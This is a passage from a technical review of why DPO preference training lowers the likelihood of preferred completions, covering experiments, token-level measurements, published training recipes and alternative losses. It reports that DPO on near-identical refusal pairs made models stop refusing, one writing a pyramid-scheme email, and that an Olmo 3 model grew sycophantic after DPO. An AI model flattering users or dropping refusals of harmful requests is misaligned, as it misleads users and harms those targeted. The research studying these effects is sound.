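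The sentiment task isolates one cause well because the versions of the data differ only in the words around the label. The evidence about individual tokens is more limited. Yuan and colleagues gathered it from a fourth version of the task, with completions such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and mapped the token-by-token cosines for only one example.

They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts, using the same pairs with different losses, to test whether the weights on the two gradients matter as the theory predicts. With DPO, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred completions fell on held-out pairs. With four losses that directly reward the preferred completion, its log-probability rose. SPPO, which gives each completion its own target, raised the log-probability of the preferred completion and lowered that of the dispreferred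 one. In every case, the two log-probabilities tended to rise and fall together from step to step, even when their overall trends differed.

### Pairs selected by similarity

Razin and colleagues used their similarity measure, the CHES score, to find out which pairs cause displacement in real preference data, which has long completions and many prompts. They scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and formed five subsets of 512 pairs each: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch (16 updates) and measured the change in the average log-probability of that subset's preferred completions. They did this three times for each subset.

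The order of the results matched the order of the scores exactly in every model tested. Preferred completions became less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. The result held with IPO and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human judgements.

Two simpler measures, edit distance and the inner product of the two completions' last hidden states, failed the same test. For almost every subset chosen with these measures, the preferred completions became more likely, and the few falls were small. A subset chosen with an uninformative measure is close to a random sample, so this suggests that displacement came from particular pairs and was not the normal result of 16 updates on ordinary ones.

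Differences in length make the results harder to interpret. High-scoring pairs usually have a longer dispreferred completion, while low-scoring pairs usually have a longer preferred one. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B consists of two solutions to a word problem about birdhouses. The preferred solution has 210 tokens and the dispreferred one has 425. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred completion is a 508-token crab bisque recipe and the dispreferred one is a 16-token heading with no recipe. Someone could probably have sorted these pairs correctly by length alone, and neither comparison measure captures the difference in length.

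This doesn't count against the theory, which predicts that a longer dispreferred completion does more damage. But the test doesn't show how much the hidden states add beyond a simple token count. The refusal experiment is more informative here because it uses a length-corrected version of the score.

### The refusal experiment

Developers often train a model that is already fairly safe to be safer still. Razin and colleagues imitated this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. They took their prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests, and used about 370 for training and 65 for testing.

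For each prompt, the model wrote two responses and a second model judged whether each was a refusal. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. Razin and colleagues then ran DPO for one epoch, or about twelve updates. The sole purpose of the training was to make the model refuse, and it had the opposite effect:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
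|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates for the test prompts fell by similar amounts. One training prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused twice in almost the same words, and the reward model scored one refusal higher than the other. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the email.

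Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. As with "No" and "Never", training had to separate two completions that mean the same thing. The log-probability of the preferred completions fell by an average of 59 in Gemma-2B-IT and 48 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The model in training generated both completions in every pair, so the pairs were on-policy and the dispreferred completions were not unlikely under the model. The squeezing account predicts the mildest effects for such pairs, but the effects here were severe. This supports the view that similar completions can cause displacement even in on-policy pairs.

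The published figures also let us roughly estimate the shares of the other pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the time and more than 70% of the pairs had two refusals, so fewer than about 9% contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. More than about 21% had two non-refusals, which means that even the "preferred" completion was a harmful answer. These shares are approximate because the model wrote the pairs at a higher sampling temperature than the one used to measure refusal rates. Razin and colleagues tested whether the pairs with two non-refusals caused the whole drop in refusal rates by training separately on those pairs and on pairs with two refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases.

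Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest one at which the loss still ended below its starting value. That rate was 50 times the one in the percentile test. The result shows how badly this pipeline can go wrong under aggressive training, but a developer who uses a lower rate and mixes in other data may see a much smaller effect. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, because DPO has improved many models there.

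### Filtering, an NLL term and more distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues compared three ways to prevent the drop: keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, adding an NLL term, and replacing the pairs with more distinct ones from SORRY-Bench. Each SORRY-Bench pair contained a refusal and a non-refusal, drawn from human-labelled responses from many models.

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
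|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | falls |
| DPO with an NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | does not fall |
| DPO on distinct pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | does not fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rises more than with the NLL term |

All three methods prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering did not prevent displacement. In Gemma-2B-IT, the preferred completions lost almost as much log-probability with filtering as without it, yet the model still refused more often. The log-probability of the preferred completion is therefore a poor predictor of the model's behaviour. The low-scoring pairs mostly contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, and training on them can make one particular refusal less likely while making refusals in general more likely, which is benign displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

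The NLL term, by contrast, raised the log-probability of the preferred completions but improved refusals less, probably because it rewards every preferred completion, including those in pairs where neither completion is a refusal. Such pairs would make up more than a fifth of the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since Razin and colleagues chose the strength of the term by its refusal rate on the training prompts.

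Filtering also reduces the amount of training, which is a confound. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32, so one epoch is a single update instead of twelve. Less training could explain why refusals did not drop, but not why they increased. A run on 18 random pairs would help separate the effect of less training from the effect of choosing particular pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55, worked equally well, but keeping more brought the drop back. This fits the rough count of only about 30 pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal in the data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A larger subset has to include pairs whose responses are both refusals or both non-refusals.

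The distinct pairs contrasted the two completions more strongly, but their refusals also came from other models, and training on them used a learning rate five times lower because higher rates were unstable. Pan and colleagues argue from their theory that the quality of the preferred completions limits what DPO can achieve, and that once two completions differ enough, making the dispreferred one worse helps little. Better refusals may therefore account for part of the result, but they can't explain why filtering succeeded, since it kept the model's own responses and changed only the selection of pairs.

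### Tracking completions outside the pair

None of these experiments followed the probability of whole texts outside the pair, which is difficult because there are so many. Yan and colleagues avoided the problem with their toy network, which has only ten possible responses. Eight appear in the data and start with a probability of 0.12 each, which leaves 0.02 for each of the two unseen responses. Later in the 500 epochs of DPO, the preferred responses lost probability to the two unseen ones.

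To imitate off-policy pairs, they also started some responses at a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.12. They report that on-policy DPO is less affected by the decline because a dispreferred response that starts out likely takes longer to become very unlikely. On-policy DPO also did better in their tests on real models. The toy network shows that lost probability can go to responses outside the data, but it has no tokens and only two unseen responses, so it can't show which texts would gain probability in a language model.

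Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they also prepared other completions, including paraphrases written by ChatGPT, preferred answers to other prompts, an unrelated sentence about a purple cat, and random strings of words. They measured the log-probability of each completion every 25 updates.

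During supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completions, paraphrases of those completions became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. For a given prompt, the preferred answers to other training prompts kept becoming more likely, even though they were never paired with it in training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this second effect is one source of hallucination, because the model learns to answer one question with parts of the answer to another.

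During DPO, all the tracked completions, including the unrelated ones, eventually lost log-probability. The preferred completion fell more slowly than its paraphrases, and the dispreferred completion fell faster than its paraphrases. The paraphrases of the preferred completion fell more slowly than those of the dispreferred one. Training on one text therefore also affects similar texts, though more weakly. But each of these texts had a log-probability of around −100 or lower, so together they had almost no probability, and the probability they lost can't have made anything else noticeably more likely.

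To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred completion, given the prompt and that completion's earlier tokens, and summed the log-probabilities of these top tokens. If the preferred completion is "It is Paris", the sum covers the top token after the prompt, after "It" and after "It is". Within eight epochs the sum rose from −113 to −63. The log-probability of the preferred completion rose more slowly during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

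The model had clearly come to assign higher probability to its top choices, as the squeezing account predicts. But Ren and Sutherland selected the top token again at each measurement, so the sum would also have risen if a different token had overtaken the original one, which the geometric account allows. A better test would track the tokens that were most probable before DPO began.

They also varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning before DPO. The probabilities of all the tracked completions fell faster during DPO after ten epochs of fine-tuning than after one epoch or none. More fine-tuning makes the model's distributions more peaked, which strengthens squeezing. It also makes the reference model's samples more like the preferred completions, and *From r to Q* predicts larger falls for that reason. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

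### Fine-tuning on the dispreferred completions first

If squeezing is worst when the dispreferred completion is unlikely, making that completion more likely before DPO should reduce the effect. Ren and Sutherland tested this by including both the preferred and dispreferred completions in supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

The curves changed as they had predicted. During DPO, the other completions fell more slowly than in the standard procedure. The sum for the top tokens dropped sharply at the start and then rose more slowly. Ren and Sutherland also had ChatGPT and Claude 3 compare the answers of the two models. The share of comparisons won by the model with the extra fine-tuning was:

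| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the model was slightly worse, as expected after training on poorer answers. Afterwards it was better according to both judges, though by very different margins. Its fine-tuning data also contained twice as many completions, so some of the benefit may come from additional training rather than weaker squeezing.

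The remedy is unlikely to help with pairs like those in the refusal experiment. The model had written those dispreferred completions itself, so they were already likely before DPO, and the log-probability of the preferred completions still fell by 48 to 59.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the language models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2023 or 2024, though GPT-2 is from 2019. The mechanisms do not depend on a particular size, and Ren and Sutherland saw the same trends in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, but the effects may differ in strength in larger models. For "Yes" over "No", the largest fall was 0.69 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.22 in the 2-billion one and 0.96 in the 8-billion one. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

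Later work partly supports these findings. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports that probability moves to responses outside the training data. A one-step experiment by Kim and colleagues, from the same year, had more mixed results. A training step on a single pair did not lower the probability of the preferred answer, but a step on all the pairs lowered the probability of many preferred answers. A single pair can cause displacement, as the one-token experiments show, but may not when the answers are long. Neither study tested whether a newer model would also lose its refusals.

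If a model refuses 95% of the time, both of its responses will be refusals for at least 90% of prompts. The pipeline from the refusal experiment would therefore produce even more pairs of near-identical refusals for a more cautious model than it did for the two models from 2024.

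## Measurements from full training runs

In ordinary preference training, a model trains on tens of thousands of pairs or more, each only once or a few times. The log-probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred completions commonly fall in such runs, including on held-out pairs. Whether the fall makes the model's answers worse depends on its size, which tokens it affects and what people want from the answers.

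### Both completions on held-out pairs

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) plotted the whole distribution of log-probabilities before and after DPO. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that Meng and colleagues had fine-tuned on chat data, ran one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback, and evaluated both models on UltraFeedback's test pairs. Before DPO, most preferred and dispreferred completions clustered near the top of the range. After DPO, both peaks had dropped sharply and more completions had low log-probabilities. The average log-probability fell for both kinds.

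No test pair contributed to the training gradient, so this fall must come from what the model learned from other prompts. It is therefore weak evidence of how often training on a pair lowers the probability of that pair's own preferred completion. To estimate that, we can use the gradients of the two completions in each test pair, which Yang and colleagues computed before DPO. The inner product of the two gradients was positive in 71.4% of pairs. In 81.7% it was smaller than the squared norm of the dispreferred completion's gradient, so a small step on the pair alone would make the dispreferred completion less likely. In the other 18% or so, the step would make that completion more likely. Both completions can become less likely only if the inner product meets both conditions, and the two percentages imply that it does in about 53% of pairs. The share of pairs in which both would become less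 likely can be no higher than this, because the inner product must also exceed the squared norm of the preferred completion's gradient.

The fall also occurs in much larger models. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the likelihoods of both completions dropping consistently while the gap between them grew, even when the preferred completions were high quality.

### A few tokens with very large falls

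The same total fall in a completion's log-probability can come from a small change at every token or a large change at a few. Im and colleagues measured each token's log-ratio, the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. After DPO on UltraFeedback, most tokens' log-ratios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were between −2.5 and 2.5. But the token with the lowest log-ratio in each completion typically had a value near −10, which means it had become about 22,000 times less likely.

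They give exact counts for two other models. The last row of the table follows from the rows above it:

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens examined | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Average log-ratio | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Tokens with a log-ratio below −2 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average log-ratio of those tokens | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Lowest log-ratio | −22.6 | −57.4 |
| Those tokens' share of the net fall | 68% | 68% |

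The last row overstates how concentrated the fall is, because tokens that gained probability cancel many of the smaller losses. If Mistral's log-ratios followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, tokens below −2 would still account for 44% of the net fall. But these tokens would average −2.4 under the bell curve, and they actually average −4.1, which is stronger evidence that the fall is concentrated.

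Many of the outliers carry little of an answer's meaning. In OLMo, a fifth of the outliers were whitespace, nearly all of it line breaks, and about 4% were end-of-text markers. In Mistral, the most frequent outliers included full stops, line breaks and the word "the".

Large drops on a few tokens can greatly lower a completion's total log-probability without changing much of what the model writes. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the log-probability of one falls by 10 while the others stay the same. If that token had a probability of 0.001 before training, its alternatives together gain less than 0.001, so the model's behaviour hardly changes. If the same total fall is instead spread evenly over 200 tokens with a probability of 0.60 each, the alternatives gain about 0.03 at each position, and the model picks a different token at about six more positions on average.

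Im and colleagues suggest that this concentration explains why DPO improves generation despite displacement. In their experiments, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, from 18.8% to 21.7% for Llama, from 18.2% to 23.7% for Mistral and from 4.5% to 9.0% for OLMo. But the models' average scores on seven multiple-choice benchmarks fell by between 1.58 and 3.25 points, and Llama lost more than nine points on two of them.

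The explanation is plausible, but it depends on how likely the outlier tokens were before training, which the counts do not show. If the token in the example had started at 0.5 instead of 0.001, the model would now almost always write something else at that position, which could change the rest of the answer. A good test would be to restore the outliers' original probabilities and see whether the model's answers change.

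### Does a lower log-probability mean worse answers?

Lambert writes that the exact practical impact of falling probabilities is not well known. Several groups have compared log-probabilities with the quality of a model's answers, and the relationship is not linear.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss called SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. For every checkpoint, they compared the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, with the average implicit reward of held-out preferred summaries. As this reward fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. When $\beta$ was small enough to allow large changes, the models were often at their best after only a quarter of an epoch. For DPO and SLiC,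 neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was a good predictor of the win rate.

The study concludes that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The plot does not establish that they are necessary. As *From r to Q* argued, the average implicit reward of preferred completions roughly measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. A model has to move to improve, so improvement will come with some fall in likelihood under this setup, whether or not the fall itself helps.

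Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They tracked the average log-probability per token of held-out preferred completions, and used a reward model to estimate how often each checkpoint's answers would beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo on 433 prompts. The checkpoints with the highest estimated win rates had middling log-probabilities, and a quadratic curve fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line. Log-probability did not correlate significantly with answer length, so length is unlikely to explain the pattern.

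The best log-probability also depended on the task. Models with lower log-probabilities wrote more varied answers, while those with higher ones did better on two sets of factual questions, whether a program scored the answers by counting matching words or GPT-4o graded them for correctness.

Shi and colleagues recommend watching the model's next-token distribution for signs that training has gone too far. With DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, a measure of how evenly they share probability, rose at first and later fell. The turning point often coincided with the peak in answer quality. Their explanation is that the tokens of the preferred completion start out more likely than their competitors, so lowering their probability evens out the distribution. Once they become less likely than their competitors, further training concentrates probability on other tokens, which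 resembles the squeezing effect. The hinge loss failed in a different way, as the entropy kept rising while the ten most likely tokens lost probability as a group, so the model more often chose tokens outside that group.

Large differences in log-probability can be harmless. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, on the preferred test completions. It was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift, a variant that gives the dispreferred completion slightly less weight. The geometric means were therefore about 0.05 and 0.22, and over 200 tokens the log-probabilities would differ by 289. Yet the models scored almost the same on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers out of ten. DPO's score of 6.51 and DPO-Shift's 6.44 were both well above the 5.64 of the model before preference training.

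Im and colleagues report two cases in which the model with the larger fall performed better. With N-DPO, the average log-ratio was −0.48 in Mistral and −0.38 in OLMo, compared with −0.30 and −0.16 with DPO, but N-DPO did better on both AlpacaEval 2 and the multiple-choice benchmarks. The runs also used different learning rates or values of $\beta$, so the larger fall may not have caused the improvement.

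### Harm that the preferred log-probability does not reveal

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is the clearest case of displacement occurring alongside dangerous behaviour. Other harms are harder to connect to the preferred completions because they involve answers that are not in the preference data.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied factual errors that models make with high confidence. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to the post-trained version of each, and counted wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the post-trained models between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10-fold to 35-fold depending on the model. When the researchers resampled these answers, 68% of the errors recurred, so asking the model again would often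 not expose the mistake.

Confident correct answers also became more common, but confident answers were less likely to be correct. For Mistral-7B, 96% of the base model's confident answers were correct, compared with 75% after post-training. Overall accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6%. Chat formatting explains only part of the change, since the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when both received the same plain prompts.

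One would expect squeezing to produce a model that gives a false name nearly all the probability. But most of these comparisons span all of post-training, which also includes supervised fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues conclude from a series of Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints that supervised fine-tuning narrows the distribution and that preference optimisation then widens the gap between the top token and its competitors. They measured the probabilities of the models' own answers, so the results do not show whether preferred completions became less likely in the same runs.

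Damage can also occur when the preferred log-probability hardly moves. Yuan (2026; not the Yuan who proposed gradient entanglement), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with an NLL term. Over eight runs, the log-probability per token of preferred completions stayed within 0.1 of its starting value, while that of dispreferred completions fell by about 14. This fall accounted for more than 96% of the margin.

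The effect on the model's abilities varied widely between three tasks:

| Task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in the correct answer's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call in JSON | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | −30 | −1.47 |

The sorting task requires the model to reply with only a short label. Most of the preferred completions in the training data were prose answers of about 200 words, which may have taught the model to avoid such short replies. But the extraction task was also absent from the preference data, and accuracy on it barely changed. Signs of the problem appeared in the log-probabilities of each task's correct answers but not in those of the preferred completions. Yuan did no runs without the NLL term, so it is unclear whether the term limited the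 damage or contributed to it.

Two measurement problems in this study probably affect other studies too. Partway through training, measured extraction accuracy fell to 62%, but it was 99% once the scoring accepted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer. The model had moved probability to another way of writing the same answer, which is a benign form of displacement. The margin also depended on numerical precision. It was about 7 with the four-bit weights Yuan used for training and about 3 with 16-bit weights.

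### What developers changed in published recipes

The Nemotron-4 team added an NLL term to counter the falling likelihoods. This term teaches the model to imitate the preferred completion even if it is poor, so they used a reward model to select pairs whose preferred completion was good. They also objected that DPO ignores how much better one completion is than the other, and so makes the model unlearn good answers that ranked lower. Their loss, reward-aware preference optimisation, accounts for the size of this difference.

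*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes to DPO. Llama 3's developers added an NLL term with a coefficient of 0.2 to preserve formatting and keep preferred completions from becoming less likely. They also left formatting tokens, including the marker that ends an answer, out of the loss. When these tokens were included, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The developers suspected this happened because the loss was pushing the same token's probability up in one completion and down in the other.

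The end marker follows different text in each completion, so the increase in its probability from the preferred completion and the decrease from the dispreferred one need not cancel. The marker can become less likely, so that the model keeps writing after it should have finished, or more likely, so that it stops too early. The developers saw both faults. End-of-text markers were also among the outlier tokens that Im and colleagues found.

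Later recipes made similar changes. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes an NLL term with the same coefficient, which it calls crucial for performance, and the same masking of end markers. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, includes an NLL term to keep the probability of good preferred completions from falling. Ling's developers then ran a separate round of DPO on pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting. They masked everything except the formatting in these pairs so that the loss would not lower the probability of valid reasoning in the dispreferred completions.

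The strength of an NLL term depends on $\beta$ and on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens, as well as on its coefficient. TeleChat2.5 used $\beta = 0.1$. With that value, a coefficient of 0.2 makes the weight on the preferred side five times that on the dispreferred side at the start of training, when $w = 0.5$, if both losses sum log-probabilities over tokens. If the NLL term is instead averaged over a 200-token answer, the ratio is only 1.02.

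Developers can't tell which parts of a recipe helped just because it produced a good model. To test whether an NLL term helps, they need two runs that differ only in that term. Agreement between recipes is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers copy one another. For example, TeleChat2.5 took its masking from Llama 3.

*Olmo 3* (2025) compares length-normalised DPO, without an NLL term, with further supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred completions from the same data. The model, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, had an average benchmark score of 70.3 before this stage, 64.5 after the fine-tuning and 72.9 after DPO. Directly raising the log-probability of the preferred completions therefore lowered the average, while training on the contrast between them and worse ones raised it, so a strong NLL term might well have been a mistake here. DPO did reduce the score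 for following precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2. The developers also stress the importance of stopping early. Most reasoning models before Olmo 3 had no preference training, though SmolLM 3 did.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), on which Olmo 3's pairs are based, trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with preferred completions from a Qwen model that scored 11.4 points lower on average than Tülu. Tülu still improved by 2.1 points. When the preferred completions are worse than what the model would normally write, training that improves the model may well also make them less likely.

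Better benchmark scores can hide other changes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage as before it, and that the rate stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs that GPT had judged, so the choice of data explains at least part of the increase.

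A fault elsewhere in the training recipe can also reduce accuracy during DPO, and this could easily be mistaken for harm from displacement. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on Olmo 3's preference data for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. At first, DPO made the model less accurate, but the same recipe did not reduce the accuracy of an ordinary model. The developers suspected the two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, because they had tuned both for much higher learning rates. When they switched both off, DPO improved the quality of the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.

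## Experiments that change the loss or the data

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO that are meant to stop the preferred completion from becoming less likely. If a change aimed at one suspected cause prevents the drop in probability, that is evidence for that cause, unless competing explanations predict the same result. Preventing the drop doesn't by itself show that the model gives better answers.

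Most of the new losses change the weights $d^+$ and $d^-$ that multiply the two completions' gradients. The log-ratios $\ell^+ = \log x^+$ and $\ell^- = \log x^-$ measure how far each completion's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. APO-zero is one form of anchored preference optimisation, and $\sigma'$ is the derivative of $\sigma$.

| Loss | Formula | $d^+/d^-$ |
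|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell^+ - \ell^-)\big)$ | 1 |
| DPOP | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell^+ - \ell^- - \lambda\max(0, -\ell^+))\big)$ | $1+\lambda$ if $\ell^+ < 0$, otherwise 1 |
| APO-zero | $\sigma(\beta\ell^-) - \sigma(\beta\ell^+)$ | $\sigma'(\beta\ell^+)\,/\,\sigma'(\beta\ell^-)$ |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell^+ - f\ell^-)\big)$ | $1/f$ |
| Bounded DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell^+ - \log(\lambda x^- + 1 - \lambda))\big)$ | $1 + (1-\lambda)/(\lambda x^-)$ |

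For the pair whose gradients have norms 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, the ratio has to be between 1.6 and 2.5 for the preferred completion's probability to rise and the dispreferred one's to fall. All the alternatives to DPO in the table can have ratios above 1, so gradient entanglement predicts that they can slow or stop the fall in the preferred completion's probability. The squeezing account predicts the same, because it attributes that fall to the push against the dispreferred completion. We therefore can't tell from the success of these losses which account is right.

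### Raising the preferred completion directly

The penalty in DPOP applies only while $\ell^+$ is negative. With $\lambda = 1$ the ratio is then 2, which is inside the band in the example. With a much larger $\lambda$, both completions rise until the preferred one returns to its reference probability, where the penalty stops applying. DPOP should therefore keep preferred completions close to their reference probabilities. While the penalty applies, lowering both log-probabilities equally increases the loss, whereas in DPO it leaves the loss unchanged, so their level is undetermined.

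An NLL term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, pushes up the probability of the preferred completion throughout training. It can help a lot when the preferred completions are known to be correct. In 2024, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on school maths problems, with correct solutions preferred over incorrect ones. After one round, accuracy was 73% with the term and 62% with ordinary DPO.

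The results are very different on UltraFeedback, where "preferred" only means better than another model's answer. Im and colleagues trained three models on it with each loss. The table gives each model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the change in its average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
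| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with an NLL term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

DPOP left Mistral and OLMo almost exactly at their original win rates, as expected from a loss that keeps the model close to its starting point. The NLL term hurt Llama far more. It trains the model to imitate the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023, so many of them are probably worse than what Llama 3.1 would write itself.

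The Llama model trained with the NLL term also ranked 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly by its length-normalised implicit reward, compared with 75% for DPO and 50% for guessing. Too much weight on the preferred side could cause this, because above the band the dispreferred completion rises as well. Poor tuning is another possible cause. On the older AlpacaEval 1, the same combination of model and loss scores 76% in the main results and 94% in the appendix, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the settings.

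Anchored preference optimisation, which the developers of SmolLM 3 used, comes in two versions for preferred completions of different quality. APO-zero is for preferred completions that are better than the model's own answers. Its ratio starts at 1, like DPO's. After the probabilities fall from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.01, the ratio is about 3 (with $\beta = 1$), so the preferred side gets more weight if the dispreferred completion has moved further. APO-down is for preferred completions that are worse than the model's own answers:

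$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(\beta\ell^+) - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell^+ - \ell^-)\big)$$

At the start of training, the loss gives the preferred completion zero weight. This weight becomes negative as the margin grows, so by design the loss lowers the probability of the preferred completion as well as that of the dispreferred one.

### Weakening the push against the dispreferred completion

DPO-Shift multiplies the dispreferred log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. Yang and colleagues show that this helps the preferred completion at the expense of the margin. Substituting the weights $\beta w$ and $f\beta w$ into the formulas for a single step gives

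$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - f\langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta M_\theta \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - (1+f)\langle g^+, g^-\rangle + f\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the changes under DPO, where $f = 1$, leaves $C(1-f)\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ for the preferred completion and $C(1-f)(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2)$ for the margin. The first difference is positive when the gradients have a positive inner product. The second is negative when the inner product is smaller than the squared norm of the dispreferred gradient, as it was in most of the test pairs. In the example with norms 1 and 2, setting $f = 0.5$ turns the preferred completion's fall of 0.6 into a rise of 0.2, but the margin grows by only 0.6 instead of 1.8.

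In practice a much smaller change was enough. Even $f = 0.99$ visibly shifted the preferred completions of Llama 3 8B towards higher probabilities and hardly changed the margins. A 1% change in one weight can matter this much if the two effects that raise and lower the probability of a typical preferred completion nearly cancel, because a slight imbalance then determines whether that probability rises or falls over the course of training.

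Yang and colleagues also tried $f = 1.05$, and the model soon produced unreadable text, probably because it could keep reducing the loss by making both completions less likely. If both log-probabilities fall by $k$, the expression inside $\sigma$ changes by $\beta(f-1)k$. This change is positive when $f$ is above 1, so the loss decreases. When $f$ is below 1, the change is negative and the loss increases. DPO has $f = 1$, so a joint fall leaves its loss unchanged, which supports the view that the loss does not determine the level of the log-probabilities.

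Bounded DPO, from *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much the model can reduce the loss by lowering the dispreferred completion's probability. It replaces that probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities, which is always at least $1-\lambda$ times the reference probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, lowering the dispreferred completion can therefore add at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the margin, and any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the preferred one. Long answers reach this limit quickly, because $x^-$ is close to zero once the log-probability has dropped by 10 or so. The loss then does little except raise the preferred completion, which carries the same risks as an NLL term. *Gradient-Gated DPO* instead gates the dispreferred completion's gradient.

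All these losses treat the tokens of the dispreferred completion alike. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each token $t$ its own weight:

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_u |s_u|}\right), \qquad s_t = \max\big(\langle g^-_t, g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g^-_t, g^+_{\text{all}}\rangle\big)$$

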